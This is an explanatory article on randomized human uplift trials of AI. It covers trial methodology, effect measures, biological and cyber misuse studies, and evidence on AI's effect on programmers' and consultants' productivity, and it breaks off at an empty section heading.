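# Human uplift trials of AI: evidence on research usefulness and on biological misuse

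## What is a human uplift trial?

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The uplift is the difference in results between the two groups. It can be positive, zero or negative. It may be negative if, for example, an assistant confidently gives wrong advice and its users do worse than they would have with a search engine.

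The method comes from medicine, where randomized controlled trials compare patients who receive a drug with patients who do not. Researchers now use it to estimate how much AI helps people with legitimate work such as programming, consulting or laboratory research (productivity trials), and how much it would help someone cause harm (misuse trials). Most public debate about misuse trials concerns biological weapons.

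### Why chance decides who gets the AI

Suppose a firm notices that programmers who use an AI assistant finish more work than those who do not. The assistant may have caused the gap, but the more motivated and skilled programmers may also have adopted it first, and they would have finished more work anyway. The firm cannot tell from usage logs whether the assistant caused the gap, because the logs do not record motivation.

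Every person has two possible results on a task, one with the AI and one without, but a researcher can observe only one of them. Random assignment still makes it possible to estimate the average effect of access to the AI. Because chance alone determines who is in each group, skill, motivation and other relevant traits don't systematically favor either one. The average result of the group without AI therefore estimates what the other group would have achieved without it, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the effect of access.

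The group with the system is the AI arm, and the comparison group is the control arm. People in the control arm usually have the ordinary internet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a misuse trial at the AI company Anthropic in which one group had only basic internet resources and the other also had the company's model Claude without its safeguards. If the control arm had worked with pen and paper, Claude's measured benefit would have included everything that a search engine already offers. Researchers call a model that does not refuse requests a helpful-only model, and they use it to measure what the system could contribute if its safeguards failed.

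Most testing of AI involves no such comparison. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a model answers by itself. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best models beat the scores of PhD-level experts on open-ended science questions by up to 60%. That result doesn't show whether a person without training would ask the models the right questions or spot a bad answer, or whether they could have found the same material with a search engine.

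The same body ran into this limit in 2023, when it worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to judge whether language models would make cyberattacks easier for a novice. Specialists split an attack into tasks and scored the model on each against expert performance. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but the AI Safety Institute (2024), as the body was then called, acknowledged that they had no baseline of people working without a model. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, has a similar gap. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such exercises stop once the harmful text appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it.

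### What exactly a trial estimates

A human uplift trial sets out to estimate the effect of a specific AI system on a specific outcome, for a given group of people, compared with a given alternative, over a given period. Statisticians call this quantity the trial's estimand.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that sets out 33 guidelines for such experiments, uses a sentence of this kind to test published findings. A reviewer tries to restate the finding with every slot filled, adds the effect size and its margin of uncertainty, and treats any broader claim as needing more evidence. A finding that can't be restated this way, such as "AI makes scientists more productive", usually claims too much.

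In a hypothetical trial, 40 biology students have one afternoon to complete a data analysis. Researchers randomly assign 20 to the AI arm, which can use a chatbot and the internet, and 20 to the control arm, which can use only the internet. Ten students in the AI arm complete the analysis, compared with five in the control arm. Access to this chatbot therefore raised these students' completion rate on this analysis, over one afternoon, from an estimated 25% with the internet alone to 50%. The effect being estimated, called the estimand, would be different if the participants were professors, if the chatbot were next year's model, or if the control arm could use a free chatbot.

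A trial can estimate the effect of offering people an AI tool or the effect of their using it. Suppose that only 16 of the 20 students in the AI arm ever opened the chatbot. Comparing all the students by assigned arm gives the effect of the offer, called the intention-to-treat effect, which is a gain of 25 percentage points here. If the chatbot did nothing for the four who never opened it, and nobody in the control arm used it, the whole gain came from the other 16. Their average gain, called the complier average causal effect, was 25 divided by 0.8, or about 31 points. A university deciding whether to buy licences needs the intention-to-treat effect, because some of its students will also ignore the tool. The complier average causal effect is a closer estimate for a determined attacker, who would certainly open the chatbot.

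### The measures, worked through

Trials report their results using several measures. The table shows five of them for the 40 students, based on two more invented facts, the average time each arm spent on the task and its average quality score. Quality is scored out of 100, and the scores have a standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores around the average) of 20 points in each arm.

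| Measure | AI arm | Control arm | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time ratio | 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 ÷ 60 | 0.75 |
| Mean difference | 60 points | 50 points | 60 − 50 | 10 points |
| Standardized difference | 60 points | 50 points | 10 ÷ 20 | 0.5 |
| Risk ratio | 10 of 20 succeed (50%) | 5 of 20 succeed (25%) | 50% ÷ 25% | 2 |
| Odds ratio | 10 succeed, 10 fail | 5 succeed, 15 fail | (10 ÷ 10) ÷ (5 ÷ 15) | 3 |

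A time ratio below 1 means that the AI arm was quicker. Taking 45 minutes instead of 60 is 25% less time but 33% more speed, and press releases tend to give the larger number, so the wording needs care.

The standardized difference is the gap between the arms divided by the standard deviation of scores, which measures their spread. It lets researchers compare tests with different scales, but it also depends on who took part. A ten-point gain is a standardized difference of 0.5 when the standard deviation is 20 points, but 1.0 among students of nearly equal ability whose scores have a standard deviation of 10.

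Risk ratios and odds ratios cause the most confusion. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome was usually something bad.) The risk ratio compares the shares of people who succeed, while the odds ratio compares the number of successes per failure. Whenever there is an effect, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio. In the student example, twice as many students succeeded with the chatbot, but the odds ratio is 3. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as people who had only the internet. Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely". The two statements are roughly equivalent only when success is rare. If 20% of the control arm had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that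 54% of the AI arm succeeded, or 2.7 times as many people. If half the control arm had succeeded, it would mean 82%, or about 1.6 times as many.

Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT want misuse trials to adopt one measure, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. They argue that because this ratio has no units, it can be used to compare tasks and studies that score performance differently. The invented trial gives some reason to doubt this, since the same students' results give a ratio of 2 if performance means completing the analysis and 1.2 if it means the quality score.

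The ratio also becomes infinite when nobody in the control arm succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that AI has made possible something that was out of reach before. But in a small trial, it may happen by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control arm of 20 people will have no successes more than a third of the time.

Their other proposal, which is easier to accept, is that every trial include a third condition in which the AI attempts the task alone. If the chatbot alone completed the students' analysis in 60% of attempts, the uplift would still be a doubling, from 25% to 50%, but the students would have done better to paste in the question and submit the chatbot's answer. Without the third condition, nobody can tell whether the person and the model achieved the result together or the person merely relayed the model's work.

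### How sure a trial can be

Random assignment removes systematic differences between the arms, but they can still differ by chance. With only 40 students, the AI arm may have drawn a few more of the able ones. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. For the risk ratio of 2 in the invented trial, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 4.8, so the chatbot may have slightly lowered the students' success rate or raised it nearly fivefold. With 100 students in each arm and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 1.4 and 3.0.

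The AI Security Institute's odds ratio was 4.7, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, which is implausible because the whole interval is above 1. The size of the effect is less certain, since the top of the interval is almost three times the bottom.

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention, researchers plan trials to have 80% power, and they count an effect as detected when a result at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time if the AI made no difference. The trial with 40 students would detect a true rise from 25% to 50% only about one time in three. A finding of "no significant difference" from a trial of that size is therefore weak evidence that the AI has no effect.

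Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical standards for these trials should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. The stricter threshold reduces statistical power. In one of the paper's examples, a trial with 30 people per arm has less than 20% power to detect a standardized difference of 0.4. That figure is consistent with the 0.5% threshold; at 5%, the power would be about a third. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in a misuse trial, missing a model that makes an attacker capable of causing a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. They would keep the 5% threshold, require 95% power, and let researchers conclude that a model is safe only if the data show that its effect falls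 within limits set in advance.

A trial with unlimited participants could satisfy both. Researchers can recruit only a limited number, so they have to choose, and they should base the choice on how much harm a mistake would do. The strict threshold makes sense for a company that wants to advertise a productivity gain, but in a misuse trial it would leave more real dangers unproven.

### Help with work and help with harm

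In a productivity trial, researchers can usually give people the real task or something close to it, and employers want to know the average gain. Researchers running a misuse trial cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as writing a plan or carrying out a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. The average gain is also less informative in a misuse trial, because the concern is a determined wrongdoer, who may be nothing like the average volunteer. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that findings from benign tasks do not readily carry over to malicious ones.

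Misuse trials also extend beyond biology. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, gave AI tools to half of their participants, whose skill levels varied, and asked all of them to carry out three complete attack sequences. The estimated effects on completing a sequence were generally too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Nearly everyone failed the harder sequences with or without AI, so the researchers could learn little from those sequences about whether AI helped.

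Trials of research usefulness and trials of biological misuse may measure the same ability. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested laboratory novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States because practical skill is one of the main barriers to making a biological weapon. They point out that the same uplift could support scientific discovery by teaching people skills they otherwise learn only through practice.

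### The quarrel over the word

Organizations disagree on what "uplift" covers. The broad usage comes from RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, quotes RAND's definition, under which uplift studies measure how far access to a model, relative to existing tools, "impacts human performance on a task". This definition covers any task and includes both improvements and declines in performance.

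In February 2024 the British AI Safety Institute described uplift evaluations as assessing how AI "might be used by bad actors to carry out real-life harmful tasks". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also tied the term to potentially harmful tasks. The institute has since broadened its usage, and its December 2025 report refers only to the "real-world utility" of AI systems to their users. Anthropic still associates the term with harm. The document that accompanied its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 lists two "uplift trials", both under biological risk.

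In May 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposed dropping "uplift" as a label for these experiments. Its main objection is that the word implies improvement, when access to AI may leave performance unchanged or reduce it, and that this biases how researchers design, analyse and report their studies. It adds that OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, uses it to mean a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human participants. Instead of "human uplift study", it recommends describing the design as a randomized controlled trial estimating the effect of a named system on a named outcome, for a named population, compared with a named alternative.

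*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 16 practitioners, also calls the term "a misnomer" but keeps it because policy circles have settled on it.

The charge of bias is plausible, but the paper gives no example of a trial that the label distorted. It also misdescribes its best-known target, saying that RAND's definition covers "any increases" in performance when RAND's wording also allows for a decrease. The presumption that AI improves performance does appear elsewhere. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes uplift studies as measuring whether AI systems "meaningfully enhance a user's ability to carry out tasks".

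The more serious problem is that the term is vague. A reader told that a model "provides uplift" cannot tell who gained, at what, compared with what, or whether anyone ran a randomized trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues found uplift "not well defined" when they tried to measure it, and recommended starting from an explicit account of who the attacker is and what that person has to achieve. A full statement of the estimand would supply that account, but a new name would not. If a trial includes such a statement and allows the estimate to be negative, calling the effect "uplift" does little harm.

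## How much does AI speed up programmers in randomized trials?

Estimates from randomized trials of AI coding tools range from programmers finishing a task in less than half the time to taking 19% longer. The trials tested different tools, people and kinds of work, so the estimates don't necessarily contradict each other. Since late 2025, researchers have had trouble filling a control group because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

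### The early positive results

In 2023 Peng and co-authors asked 95 professional programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly chose which programmers could use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, the programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time than the others, so they worked more than twice as fast.

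Cui and co-authors then ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Developers with access to the assistant completed 26% more tasks, measured by pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for others to review. Less experienced developers gained the most. The effect varied a good deal between employers. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a separate analysis by Cui and co-authors in which weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

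Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, criticized both designs. Writing a basic web server is unlike most software work, and the model had probably seen many similar servers in its training data. Pull request counts can mislead because a programmer can raise them without doing more work by splitting one change into several.

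### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial using real work and chose in advance to measure how long tasks took. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The projects were mature, averaging more than 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

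Each developer listed tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but not generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

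METR randomized tasks rather than developers, so each of the 16 developers did some tasks with AI allowed and others without it. Differences in skill between developers therefore could not favor one arm. The trial covered 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

METR estimated that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages showed a 34% increase, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI arm were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. METR's regression adjusts for this by using the forecasts as a measure of difficulty.

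Almost nobody expected a slowdown. METR described the study to experts in economics and machine learning and offered them money for accurate predictions. It also asked the developers for their own estimates before and after the study.

| Source of the estimate | Time on AI-allowed tasks, compared with AI-disallowed tasks |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
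| The 16 developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The 16 developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation with actual times of 0.64 for tasks where AI was allowed and 0.59 for the rest. But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, and months of working with and without AI hardly changed their minds.

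This error probably explains how the slowdown was possible. The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI. Because they were free to ignore it, it could slow them down only if they used it when it did not help. Some may have done this knowingly, since several said that working with AI took less effort. Others said they had used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, but the slowdown was similar among those who reported normal use.

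### Why were the developers slower?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI. They knew their projects very well, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. The tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions. The models lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have of a project.

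Screen recordings give some idea of how developers spent their time. METR's staff labelled developers' activities in 84 hours of usable video, at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, checking the output (9% of their time) and waiting for it (4%). They were also idle somewhat more often. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant, Ruby, described losing much of AI's benefit by looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished. Ruby said this happened much less during the trial.

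METR found evidence against six possible explanations for the slowdown. Developers mostly had the best models of the time, they rarely broke the rules, and other ways of measuring and analysing the outcome gave a similar result. The remaining ten explanations stayed open, including the most obvious one, that the developers did not yet know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is some evidence against inexperience as the cause, though much more practiced users might still have gained. METR treats the whole analysis as speculative because the trial was too small to test 21 explanations separately.

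METR's result applies to the AI tools of early 2025 and to a narrow group of developers, who knew a large code base so well that an assistant could add little. It is compatible with the field experiments, in which newer developers gained most, and METR thought small new projects might well see large gains. The finding about self-reports applies more widely, because much of the other evidence on AI and programming consists of people's own estimates. In this trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

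### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when programmers were starting to use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can do much of a task without step-by-step instructions. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new developers joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. The design was almost the same as in the first trial, but METR now paid $50 an hour.

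*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. METR concluded that the sample of developers and tasks was not fair and that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. Had the sample been fair, the change among the ten returning developers from 19% slower to 18% faster would have suggested that the tools improved greatly within a year.

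The main reason was that developers refused to take part. A growing share said they would not do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. These were presumably the people who expected most from AI. If they were right, the trial left out the developers whom AI helps most, and the average speedup among those who remained was too low. The pay cut probably made this worse, since lower pay gives people less reason to work without AI. METR believed that rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut.

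Among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

If developers withhold tasks on which AI helps, the trial can underestimate the speedup across all their work. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 10 hours to 7.5, or by 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks on which AI helps, AI cuts the total for the remaining seven from seven hours to six, or by 14%. Random assignment still gives a valid estimate for those seven tasks, but not for all ten. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only make the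 estimate for the submitted tasks more precise.

After random assignment, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Randomization doesn't correct for this, because the finished tasks in the two arms are no longer comparable. If developers gave up on the longest tasks, the control arm looks faster than it should, and AI looks less useful than it is.

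Agents also made time hard to measure. A developer can give an agent a task, work on something else for 40 minutes and come back to check the result. The task may have taken 50 minutes by the clock but only ten minutes of the developer's attention. Developers told METR that they found it hard to know which time to report. Anyone who reported the longer figure counted time spent on other work toward the AI arm. Some developers ran several agents at once, which makes the problem worse. A trial that times one task after another may miss much of the benefit of working this way.

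METR (2026) thinks the trial probably gives a lower bound on AI's effect for these developers. It also thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though the data are only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. METR notes that selection seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

Calling the estimate a lower bound assumes that developers could tell which tasks AI would speed up, since they withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because developers' expectations in early 2025 were badly wrong. A reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), offers some support for the assumption. It put the speedup at 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had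 predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. Developers' expectations may therefore have become more informative, but TFD gives no margins of uncertainty and deliberately looked for a cutoff that would yield a large gap.

TFD also tried to estimate what the trial would have found without selection. It assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favorable cases in the data, which gave a speedup of about 20%. The data cannot confirm this estimate because they don't cover the missing cases. The speedup could also be higher than 20%, since the developer who avoided tasks that AI would shorten from 20 hours to two was leaving out effects far larger than those the trial recorded.

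### Estimating the missing half

An alternative to a randomized trial is to observe people working with AI and estimate how long they would have needed without it. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful parts unaided. METR divided that estimate by the time the person spent actively typing messages. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times.

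METR considers these figures a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was much lower. METR had only 34 human estimates to check the model's estimates against. The model's were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, but most were higher. The method also leaves out work that people do without AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of ordinary work in an eight-hour day, so the overall gain is 2.5 times rather than four.

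The larger difficulty is that AI changes which tasks people take on. In the sessions METR checked for one staff member, about 47% of the estimated unaided time was for work that would not have happened without AI. Building an unnecessary tool in one hour instead of ten counts as a tenfold speedup, even though the person would have spent no time on it without AI. The research organization Epoch AI later adapted the method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, and likewise warns that it overstates the real gain.

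METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent estimated that they worked three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR prefers the questions about value because people can finish many more tasks without producing much more value.

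Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. When asked about March 2025, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times, but METR's trial had measured a slowdown in that period. The trial covered a much narrower group, so both results could be right, but the developers in it had also remembered a gain.

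Individual reports can also miss the extra work that AI creates for colleagues. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, the question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool and left out time spent dealing with AI-generated material from others.

### Comparing firms, and comparing a firm with its past

Company records can capture those costs. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed about 300 million work events from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted later or not at all. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out an increase of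 more than 12%. Code review seems to account for much of this gap, as reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent a larger share of the changes back for revision.

In this design, firms that have not yet adopted AI serve as the control group. Nobody has to give up a tool, so refusal is not a problem, but access to the AI is no longer random. The comparison works only if early and late adopters would have followed similar trends without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the time a firm needs for security checks, legal approval and pilots has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible, though a firm that wants to grow quickly may also speed up its legal approval.

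The study also helps explain why the early field experiments looked so favorable. Those experiments counted pull requests, which rose in this study without a matching rise in finished work. Researchers have not agreed on what to count instead. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, and a typical study used five of them.

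Other researchers compare a company with its own past. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company for two years, before and after its chief technology officer ordered it to double productivity with AI. The order set the measure of success as merged pull requests per engineer, meaning changes accepted into the shared code. A rise in that number would be hard to interpret, because engineers who know their employer is watching it can raise it by splitting up their work, and because three major AI models came out in the same period.

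Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, drew a stronger conclusion from a similar comparison. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that code has not become wordier. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt this, because tasks where AI was allowed produced 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, yet took longer to finish.

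METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined research results rather than the amount of code. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full. The assessment doesn't show how much faster an individual programmer works, because it compares a whole company's progress with an earlier trend, and computing power and new ideas also contribute to that progress.

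### Randomized comparisons in 2026

METR considered several ways to fix the randomized design. It could randomly assign each person to use AI for every task or for none. That would make it harder for participants to withhold particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join because they would risk losing AI for the entire study. METR could also pay more for short, intensive experiments, or go back to giving everyone the same fixed task.

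Trials with short fixed tasks can include a control group without AI, since most people can manage without it for half an hour. Recent trials of this kind are small. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 participants worked with AI and 14 without it, under a 25-minute limit. The AI group had higher completion rates on every part of the task, and all ten people who solved everything correctly had used AI. But because the groups were so unequal in size, all ten would come from the AI group about 11% of the time even if AI made no difference.

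*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), by contrast, found no speedup on the first of its two days. Robotics developers who used an agent finished only 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit, and on every task they took at least as long as the developers without AI. On one 30-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 14 and 26 minutes. The study had too few developers to establish an average effect, but it suggests that tools newer than those of early 2025 can still slow programmers down.

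The other solution is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, randomly assigned participants to either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model, Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make a script for training a language model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

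This design avoids several of the problems that undermined the 2025 follow-up. Participants have no reason to fear being assigned to the control arm, and they cannot withhold tasks, because METR sets the task. METR also counts only active human time, which excludes the minutes when an agent works alone. However, the pilot estimates a different quantity, namely how much one model improves on another for one optimization problem with a measurable score. It cannot show whether Opus 4.6 made its users faster or slower than unaided programmers.

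Observational evidence on the same model suggests caution about extending the result to everyday work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied a period in mid-2026 when developers lost and then regained access to Fable 5. The share of their pull requests that projects accepted was only 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. This is compatible with METR's pilot, because developers could use other models during the suspension and named Fable 5 in only 26.9% of their pull requests after it returned. Acceptance rate is also a weak measure of speed, since a developer who works twice as fast may have the same share of changes accepted.

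METR could in principle estimate the total effect of AI by combining comparisons between models. For example, if people worked 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, and 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, they would work 2.7 times as fast with Fable 5 as without AI. Both figures would have to come from similar people doing similar tasks, and METR would still need programmers willing to work without AI to measure the first.

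## What have trials found in consulting and in scientific research?

In the best-known trial outside programming, consultants with AI did better work in less time than those without it on one set of tasks, but gave more wrong answers on another. Far fewer trials have tested whether AI helps scientists. In the most thorough of these, researchers with AI reproduced published results about as often as those without it, but caught fewer serious errors.

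### The consulting experiment

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy. A peer-reviewed journal published the final version in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School (2026), but the consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, when it was the most capable model available.

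The 758 participants were mostly early in their careers and made up about 7% of BCG's consultants without managerial duties. The researchers first measured everyone's initial skill on a task without AI, then randomly assigned each person to one of three arms: no AI, GPT-4 through a chat interface, or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to prompt it. BCG gave all but the worst-performing 5% recognition that counted towards annual bonuses, with extra credit for the best 20%.

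About half of the consultants did 18 linked tasks on inventing and launching a new shoe, such as listing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Business students graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, and only one recommendation was correct. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer.

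| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

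On the shoe tasks, AI raised quality by 30–34% and cut the time by about a quarter. On the brand case, 65% of the consultants with AI were right, against 84% of those without. The journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes consultants with AI in its abstract as 19% less likely to be correct, but the drop is 19 percentage points, or about 23% in relative terms.

The quality gain varied with what the graders judged. It shrank to 12–14% when students of product and industrial design rated the creativity of individual shoe ideas, but was slightly larger than in the original grading when design graders marked all 18 tasks.

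### Why the effect changed sign

The researchers chose the tasks to produce this contrast. They tested possible tasks in advance and kept shoe tasks that GPT-4 handled well from a simple prompt. For the brand case, they looked for a problem that consultants could solve but GPT-4 got wrong when someone pasted in the instructions, data and interviews. They call the boundary between tasks that AI handles well and tasks it gets wrong a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

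The trial therefore estimated two effects, one for each task. Averaging them would not give the effect of AI on consulting, because the tasks weren't a random sample of consultants' work and only one was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The brand case shows that AI can make skilled people worse at a familiar kind of problem, but not how often this happens.

The researchers attribute the drop in correct answers to overreliance on GPT-4. A wrong answer from GPT-4 doesn't explain the drop by itself, because the consultants could ignore it and most of their colleagues solved the case unaided. Consultants with AI spent less time on the case, and their recommendations read better even when they were wrong. The people who graded the writing didn't know the correct answer, much like a client who receives a polished report. Advice on prompting may have reduced accuracy further, since the consultants who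 received it were right less often than those with GPT-4 alone, although a gap of that size could plausibly arise by chance (p = 0.08).

Weaker consultants seemed to gain most on the shoe tasks. According to the working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants in the lower half by initial skill scored 43% higher with AI than they had on their first task, while the upper half scored 17% higher. The researchers concluded that AI may narrow the gap between stronger and weaker professionals.

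This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial's main results because it follows only people who had AI. Some consultants land in the bottom half of a single test through bad luck, and their next score tends to rise whether or not they receive help, an effect called regression to the mean. The effect could be large here because the first score predicted the second poorly. An extra point on the first task went with only about 0.17 of a point on the shoe tasks. Comparing low scorers who had AI with equally low scorers who didn't, and doing the same for the top half, would remove the problem.

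Other trials conflict on whether AI helps weaker or stronger performers more. The journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites one in which weaker law students gained a great deal from AI while stronger ones did worse with it. In another, with small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya, strong performers benefited from AI advice, while weak performers who followed it tended to do worse.

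### Later trials of professional work

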